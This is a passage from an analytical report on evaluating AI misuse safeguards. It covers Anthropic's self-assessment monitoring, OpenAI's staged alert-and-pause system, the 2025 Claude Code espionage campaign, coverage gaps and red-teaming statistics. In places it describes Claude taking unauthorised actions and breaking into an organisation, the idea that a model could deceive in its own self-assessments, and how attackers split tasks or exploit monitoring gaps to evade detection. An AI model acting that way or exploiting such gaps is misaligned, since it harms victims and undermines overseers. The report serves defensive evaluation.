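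This review came too late to affect the incidents. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic learned a good deal from the later review about what its models have done, but q was zero for the organisation that Claude broke into in January.

### What Anthropic's self-assessment measures

The recall and false-positive rate in the example match results that Anthropic researchers reported in October. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

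The method adds little computation because the system has already processed the conversation and still holds the results in memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to read everything again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at less than 2 percent. It also reports that recall rose from about 16 percent for the smallest of four models to 96 percent for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. This kind of detection may therefore improve as models do, without anyone building a new monitor.

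Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 against the flags of a stronger classifier, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful conversations. The method flagged 78 percent of potentially harmful conversations and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure how well self-assessment reproduces the classifier's judgements.

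Recall for real harms could be higher or lower. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 80 percent of dangerous conversations, and self-assessment flags 94 percent of those. Its true recall is then at least 0.80 × 0.94, or about 75 percent. It would reach about 95 percent only if self-assessment also flagged every dangerous conversation the stronger classifier missed. This seems unlikely, because Anthropic trained Claude to write the assessments using examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. As 凤凰网 points out, Claude may miss the same things as the model it learned from.

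The method has still found things that Anthropic's other monitors missed. Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse since June. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Most of those violations had presumably taken place before the method found them.

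Self-assessment performs poorly as a way to block answers. 凤凰网 reports that blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79 percent to 54 percent. A blocked attacker learns that the last wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore runs the method silently. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the security team.

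Not alerting attackers when a monitor detects them keeps them from learning how to avoid it, but it also lets them continue until someone intervenes. A delay of a day or more is acceptable for a scam that lasts for months. In September, self-assessment helped Anthropic stop a group that was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to automate such a scam. The nightly report comes too late to stop a harm that needs only one conversation.

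Self-assessment is also better at detecting misuse by people than misbehaviour by the model. It has recorded some cases of Claude taking actions that users had not authorised. But a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could presumably deceive them in its assessments too.

### What fits inside an hour

OpenAI's monitoring of its own research works on a much shorter timescale. The system that OpenAI described in August 2026 has several stages, so the company can watch everything cheaply and reserve expensive analysis for suspicious cases:

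1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. Automated investigators examine what the first stage escalates, with each level using more computing power than the last. They look at the model's use of tools, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
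3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use, about ten times as much as self-assessment adds. However, self-assessment checks a conversation only after each response and does not investigate further.

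The last step puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. This is an improvement, because staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and advised that the test did not need to stop. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* says that responders are "required" to pause, but OpenAI says only that it expects them to. The difference could matter when the evidence is unclear and a pause would interrupt an expensive training run.

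Together, the two periods come to about an hour. The first begins when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be some time after the activity started. This delay leaves time to interrupt an intrusion that lasts for days, as the one at Hugging Face did, but not to stop someone from deleting a database.

Whether detection can stop the theft of model weights depends on how fast the network can transfer them. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, the transfer takes about 13 minutes, so the thief would probably finish before staff could respond. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 100 million bits a second, the same transfer takes about 22 hours, which gives monitors and staff more time to recognise and block the theft. A preventive control that only slows an attacker can therefore make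 detection much more useful.

The other way to gain time is to automate the response. For the public release of Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI treats this monitoring as a second layer behind alignment training and hopes future models will never trigger it.

False alarms are more disruptive when software automatically stops the user's work. If a person reviews the flag first, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the company's time and the user may never know. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, automatic stops would interrupt about 100,000 harmless conversations a day for the company in the example. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks that have no obvious connection with security. In ChatGPT and Codex,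 OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring coverage. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, and missed some other work in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

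### The espionage campaign of 2025

A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much attackers can do before they are detected. The attackers had used Claude Code to break into organisations, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal.

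Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then, the attackers had "succeeded in a small number of cases", according to Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in LexisNexis' *Anthropic discloses “highly sophisticated” AI cyberattack that manipulated Claude Code tool* (2025).

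For organisations the attackers had already entered, the monitoring was a detective control and the response was at best corrective. A warning could help a victim remove the intruders and change its passwords, but it could not retrieve data they had copied. The bans may have prevented successful attacks on the other targets, and they certainly stopped the attackers from continuing with those accounts.

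It is difficult to say how many break-ins the response stopped. If the attackers had entered four of 30 organisations, for example, it would be wrong to credit Anthropic with saving the other 26. Some of them probably had defences that would have held anyway, and the attackers could have opened new accounts or switched to another model. A fair estimate would require knowing which attacks were still under way when Anthropic banned the accounts and what happened to those targets afterwards.

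The campaign also exposed a weakness in judging requests one at a time, because the attackers divided their work into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. A monitor could recognise the operation only by connecting many of these tasks, which takes time and requires the company to keep a record of them. The approach has since spread. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a later operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

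### Gaps in coverage

If a monitor reads a share c of all traffic and has recall r on what it reads, its recall over all traffic is c × r, assuming dangerous use is spread evenly. Attackers have a reason to prefer unmonitored traffic, so the true figure may be lower.

Privacy requirements create one gap in detection. Some businesses, particularly in regulated industries, use AI models on condition that the provider keeps none of their requests or answers, an arrangement called zero data retention. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't look for patterns across sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until one version gets through. Espionage and data extortion may also be visible only across many requests.

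Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept requests and answers for 30 days when customers use its most capable models. Many customers found this hard to accept. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced an alternative that lets the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that alternative was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, which meant going back to screening requests individually.

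Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. (The term is unrelated to the safety cases that argue a model is safe to release.) The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

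The system should catch more attacks that extend over many requests, but it leaves most of the response to the customer. This works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose employee has lost an access key, or whose agent has begun to break into internal databases, has good reason to act quickly and knows its own systems better than Anthropic does.

Relying on customers to review alerts works less well if the customer is slow, short of staff or itself the source of the misuse. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot read the conversations, so Anthropic has no direct way to check a customer's claim that an alert was false. The system's effectiveness then depends heavily on which organisations Anthropic accepts and what it does if one keeps dismissing serious alerts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*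 (2026) explains that OpenAI is testing a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, which sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text.

Other gaps are accidental. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking classifiers and the logging of flagged conversations for contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges under this setting from May 2025 to April 2026.

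This failure matters for any argument that relies on several layers. If a blocking classifier misses 10 percent of attacks and a separate monitor misses 20 percent, only 2 percent escape both, provided that the two fail independently. For the contractors' traffic, one setting switched off both the preventive and the detective control, so that traffic had neither.

Companies also leave gaps deliberately to save computing power. Anthropic monitors all of some kinds of internal traffic but only a sample of others, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on the August Risk Report. A monitor that checks one session in ten will miss at least 90 percent of isolated incidents, although it may well detect a behaviour that occurs every day.

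The largest gap in detection is on computers the developer doesn't control. The developer can't see what people do there with stolen weights or an open-weight model, so its monitoring detects none of the misuse. This matters more when the model also complies with harmful requests. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave violating answers 44 percent of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16 percent, and the best two stayed below 1 percent.

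After a company detects and bans an attacker, the attacker can move to such a model. The ban may still be worthwhile if the replacement is less capable or takes time to set up. But a company that counts every banned account as a harm averted assumes that the attackers gave up.

### Benefits beyond the case at hand

The relation P = r × q covers only the harm that a monitor flags. Monitoring has other benefits, which could justify it even where q is close to zero.

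Deterrence is the least certain way that detection stops harm, because people who decide against misuse leave no trace in a company's records. Publicity about the espionage campaign evidently did not deter everyone. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 finding that criminal groups and politically motivated hackers now run similar AI-driven campaigns. But more capable models also made such attacks more attractive over the same period, so the publicity may still have deterred some people.

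Better evidence supports the claim that monitoring reveals threats nobody had planned for. A company usually builds a blocking classifier for harms it has already described, whereas a general monitor can notice others. Anthropic tested this by removing all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the data used to train self-assessment. 凤凰网 reports that recall for the missing category barely fell, and that it remained above 80 percent for fraud. In ordinary use, the method has also flagged attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train other models.

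Detection also improves preventive controls. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when the company's monitors flag harmful outputs, it can change the training rewards or the standing instructions it gives a released model. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has already helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A flag that comes a week too late for one victim can still be useful, because engineers can use the conversation to train a classifier to block the next attempt.

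## What evidence would show that a control blocks harm?

The evidence companies publish about their safeguards ranges from a one-sentence statement that a filter exists to results from thousands of hours of red-teaming. The table orders the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, using a classifier that blocks help with weapons as the example.

| Evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
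|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The company describes the classifier in a report | It may screen only some of the traffic |
| It covers the relevant routes | Records show that it screens the app, the programming interface, and use by employees and contractors | It may miss most attacks |
| It worked over a period | Logs and daily test requests show that it ran and blocked for six months | Attackers may be cleverer than the test requests |
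| It withstood skilled adversaries | Well-paid red-teamers failed to get past it | Real attackers may have more time, or may not need the blocked answers |
| People achieved less with it than without it | In a randomised trial, participants with the guarded model completed fewer tasks | Real attackers may differ from the participants or switch to another model |
| Real harm fell | Successful attacks became rarer where the company introduced the classifier | Something else may have caused the fall |

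The order reflects only how directly each kind of evidence bears on harm, so a careful red-team exercise can be worth more than a sloppy trial. Stronger evidence also doesn't make the weaker kinds unnecessary, because even a classifier that no red-teamer can beat can't block traffic that never passes through it.

### Design and operation

The PCAOB's distinction between a control's design and its operation also applies to evidence. Auditors of service companies, such as payroll and cloud providers, issue two types of report. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a "Type 2" report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months.

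Most public evidence about AI safeguards is closer to Type 1. Red-teaming is a demanding test of design, but it examines one version of a safeguard in one configuration. It could not have revealed that Anthropic had switched off its weapons classifiers for contractors, because nothing was wrong with the classifiers. A company could look for such failures by sending known harmful requests through every type of account each day and checking that the system blocks them. Anthropic's gap lasted almost a year, and a daily test from a contractor's account would probably have exposed it within a day.

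If a control includes people, an evaluation of it has to include them too. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, but staff advised that the test then under way did not need to stop. An evaluation of the tool alone would have recorded a success because the tool raised the alert.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that testers make n independent attempts to defeat a control and all of them fail. If the control really fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

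(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

A limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate per attempt gives little assurance against a persistent attacker. At that rate, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep this chance below 5 percent, the failure rate would have to be about 0.005 percent, and the developer would need some 58,000 test attempts without a failure to demonstrate it. The developer would need ten times as many to keep the combined chance for ten such attackers below 5 percent.

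These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Testers break the assumption by repeating themselves. If 30 people each have one idea and try 100 wordings of it, their 3,000 attempts may provide little more information than 30. The upper limit on the chance of success would then be nearly 10 percent for each new idea.

Attackers adapt to a control. Each refusal gives them a hint about what triggered it, so their chances improve as they go. They also look for the weakest route rather than trying routes at random, and they share what they find. A universal jailbreak might take a skilled person weeks to discover, but the next person only has to copy it. The control's failure rate per attempt then jumps from almost zero to almost 100 percent, and earlier counts of failed attacks could not have predicted when this would happen.

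Measuring the effort an attacker needs is therefore usually more informative. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's newer classifiers in about 1,700 hours. That rate is easier to interpret than one success in 198,000 attempts, although a single discovery is weak evidence for either figure. Testers who stop after 40 hours also cannot show what someone could do in 400.

### Combining layers

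Because single controls fail, developers use several, an arrangement that OpenAI calls "defense in depth". The chance that an attack gets past two controls is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each control misses 10 percent of attacks and they fail independently, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. But if the second control misses 60 percent of the attacks that the first lets through, 6 percent get past both. The second control can still have an overall miss rate of 10 percent if it misses only about 4 percent of the attacks that the first stops. A developer who tests the two controls separately gets the same results in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, the developer has to run the second control on the attacks that get past the first.

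Such overlap is likely when two controls process the same text or were trained on the same examples. For instance, a request in an obscure code may defeat both a model's refusal training and the classifier that screens its answers.

The chemical industry has a stricter way to count layers, called layer-of-protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something starts an accident, then multiply by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. Suppose someone starts to overfill a fuel tank once every ten years. An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The company compares this with the frequency it has decided to tolerate.

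Engineers credit a layer in this calculation only if it is effective, independent and auditable, the same conditions that a barrier in a bow-tie diagram must meet. The layer must be independent of whatever started the accident and of every other layer. If the alarm and the automatic shut-off use the same level gauge, engineers may credit only one of them, because a stuck gauge would disable both.

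Many combinations of AI safeguards would not count as separate layers under these conditions. A ban that follows a classifier's flag is not separate from the classifier, since a request that the classifier misses leads to no ban. Anthropic's contractor setting disabled both blocking and logging, much as a stuck gauge can disable two safeguards at once. Attackers may also search for a fault that the safeguards share, so multiplying separately measured failure rates is riskier for misuse than for industrial accidents.

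### Deciding in advance what is good enough

A company can pass any test if it chooses the pass mark after seeing the result. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose deciding on three things beforehand. The risk tolerance is the most risk anyone should accept, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per year. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, with a level the safeguard must reach.

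The indicators work as an if-then rule. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have level 3 security on RAND's scale to keep the risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. Any two of the score, the security level and the risk limit determine the third. If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, it must pause development until it can.

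For safeguards on a released model, Campos and colleagues suggest using a jailbreak test score or the number of jailbroken interactions each month as an indicator. The monthly count is seriously flawed because the company can count only the jailbreaks it notices, so worse monitoring would make the figure look better. A security level mostly describes the measures in place, which is weak evidence that they block harm unless someone tests them. Campos and colleagues want outsiders to audit these levels.

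Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI, as they do in aviation. The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues had found no AI developer that had explicitly set a tolerance in the form they recommend. They concede that connecting a test score to a probability of damage remains difficult, so a key control indicator today would depend heavily on expert judgement. Outsiders could still use it to check whether the company had met its own standard, which they cannot do with OpenAI's unpublished levels.

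### From red-team effort to estimated risk

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out a procedure in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans further assessment after release, and justifies the conclusion.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through this procedure for a hypothetical developer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an "inability" safety case, which argues that a model cannot do the dangerous thing, from a "control" safety case, which argues that safeguards stop people from using a dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues need the control kind, because their imaginary model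 could help a novice with less than $30,000 to cause harm on a large scale. They estimate the risk as follows:

1. **Write the requests.** Experts on the threat draw up a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. **Measure the effort.** Red-teamers try to get answers from the guarded model. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given time.
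3. **Add the cost of bans.** Constant bans would interrupt the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.
4. **Describe the attackers.** Experts estimate how many people make a serious attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the model and with an unguarded version.
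5. **Shift the curve.** The developer adds the time spent evading safeguards to the time an attacker would have needed anyway.
6. **Subtract the existing risk.** The difference between the risk with the guarded model and the risk with no model is the model's contribution.

The fifth step uses the formula

p<sub>guarded</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>unguarded</sub>(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success after a given time, r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number they would make per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the time they spend evading safeguards to get those r answers. The expected damage per year is then

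R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist.

In the table's invented example, evasion adds two months to the time needed to get one month's worth of answers from the guarded model, and nine months to the time needed to get three months' worth. Three months with the guarded model are therefore as useful as one month with the unguarded model, and 12 months with the guarded model are as useful as three with the unguarded one.

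| Attackers persist for | People per year | Chance of success, no model | Chance of success, unguarded model | Chance of success, guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 4 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 12 months | 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.09** | **1.00** | **0.18** |

The unguarded model adds 0.91 successes a year and the guarded model adds 0.09, so the safeguards remove about 90 percent of the added risk. Most of this reduction comes from people giving up, so the estimate is sensitive to how persistent people are, which no red-team exercise measures. If four people a year persisted for 12 months instead of one, the guarded model would add 0.24 successes a year, even with the same safeguards.

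Clymer and colleagues require the developer to continue red-teaming after release and to respond within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. They simulate the worst case, in which someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example values, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a response within a month is fast enough. A month would be much too slow for a harm that needs only a few days of help, and they leave that problem open.

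They describe their calculation as a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. They treat attempts as independent and assume in the simulation that a published jailbreak attracts no additional attackers, which seems optimistic. The list of premises behind the estimate is probably more valuable than the estimate itself. The premises include representative requests, deployed safeguards at least as good as those tested, red-teamers who are more capable than the attackers and have no stake in the company, and safeguards that stay switched on. Readers can check or dispute each premise separately. For example, Anthropic's contractor setting would have violated the last one.

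### A trial with safeguards on and off

Experts estimate the chances of success in this model, but a trial could measure some of them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the nearest example, a laboratory trial, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers commonly use in gene therapy.

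Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group got further through most procedures. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

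The trial ran the models with their safety classifiers off, so its result cannot support a claim that classifiers block harm. The trial also did not test experts, teams or a dangerous pathogen, and far more capable models have appeared since mid-2025.

A trial of safeguards could add a third group, who would use the same models with the classifiers on. Comparing the unguarded group with the internet group would show how much the models help, and comparing it with the guarded group would show how much of that help the safeguards remove. If the unguarded models gave no measurable help, as in the main result of Hong and colleagues, the trial could not measure the safeguards' effect because there would be no help for them to remove.

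Classifiers should allow ordinary work with a harmless virus, so the developers would have to set them to treat the trial's practice tasks as forbidden. The guarded group would also need permission and time to get around the classifiers, and a reward for succeeding. Otherwise the trial would measure only how the safeguards affect people who accept a refusal.

The trial would also have to be large. Suppose that 6 percent of people succeed with a guarded model and 12 percent with an unguarded one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group, or more than 1,000 in a trial with three groups. If they measured an easier outcome, they would need fewer people, about 200 in each group to detect a difference like the one in cell growth.

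### When there is no harm to count

The worst harms are so rare that they provide little or no evidence of whether a control works. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or very large, which leaves little opportunity to learn from repeated experience. If a catastrophe would happen on average once in 50 years without safeguards, the probability of five years without one is about 90 percent. If safeguards cut the risk tenfold, the probability rises to about 99 percent. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

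One reply is that other industries manage without such data. Aircraft engineers work out which sequences of smaller failures could cause a catastrophic one and estimate the probability of each step, instead of flying a new aircraft for a billion hours to count catastrophic failures. Campos and colleagues recommend the same for AI. A company can measure how many jailbreaks worked, how many hours it took to fix them and what share of alerts staff answered in time, even though it cannot count engineered epidemics.

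This reply is only partly convincing. Engineers have studied for decades how aircraft parts fail, while AI models change every few months and their attackers adapt. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. An estimate built from many steps can also be badly wrong if it omits a route to harm.

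Evidence can also come from common harms. Fraud and ordinary cyberattacks happen often enough to count, so a company could introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its accounts and compare the number of confirmed scams in each half. It would need to detect scams the same way in both halves, and some offenders would presumably move to unprotected accounts or other models. Fewer scams in the protected half would show that the safeguard works against people with a real motive. This would be weaker evidence about someone planning a biological attack, who may be more patient than a fraudster.

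The objection also does not shift the burden of proof. A company that cannot get good evidence that a control works has no basis for claiming that the control greatly reduces risk, even if it has good reasons for lacking the evidence. It can still use a control whose effect is easier to demonstrate, such as withholding the model.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It doubts that such documents can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about safety cases for AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

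*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training, which require documentation covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.

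The veto is a deployment gate applied earlier, during training, and the automatic pause gives monitoring a response that does not depend on someone being awake. The dissenting report may be the best feature, because people who have spent months on a model are poorly placed to find the flaw in their own case for it. However, the listed requirements include no maximum failure rate. For example, they call for monitoring with high recall but do not specify a figure. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally when it published them, so they are evidence of how its process is designed but not yet of how it works in practice.

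### Assessment by outsiders

Most of the evidence in this field comes from the company that makes the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in other industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor.

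Outsiders have mostly tested models shortly before release, through the kind of interface customers use. These tests can show whether a model refuses a request, but not whether anyone answers the company's alerts at night. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but the dates of the incident support the argument.

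*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a GovAI paper, recommends giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually inside the company's offices. In an early example from March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a second example, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

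Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously and to cover at least monitoring, the restrictions on internal agents, and alignment. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and serious unresolved problems would go to its board and eventually to a government body. Continuous access can provide evidence about how the controls operate, which a visit of a few days cannot. The evaluators would be a detective control, since they could report a weak safeguard but not stop a release.

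Evaluators would see trade secrets and take up engineers' time, and they might uncover something that exposes the company to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues think vetting, supervision and agreed rules on publication can manage these problems, as they do in banking and nuclear power.

A poor assessment arrangement could also make a weak safeguard look better than it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system might do more to protect AI companies than people. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*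 (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. This is useful because it is hard for a company to fail an assessment that doesn't test a specific claim.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

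### A checklist for published claims

1. Which harmful event does the claim concern, and does the control stop that event or only reveal it?
2. Does the control cover every important route, including employees, contractors and stolen weights?
3. Is there evidence that it operated throughout the period, or only that it passed a test once?
4. Who tried to defeat it, how long did they have, what did they stand to gain, and could they adapt?
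5. If nobody succeeded, how many truly different attempts did they make, and what failure rate does that rule out?
6. If the claim relies on several layers, did anyone test the later ones on attacks that had beaten the earlier ones?
7. If it relies on detection, how often does the response arrive in time?
8. What result would have made the company withhold the model, and did it say so before the test?
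9. Which outsiders checked the evidence, what could they see, and were they free to publish what they found?
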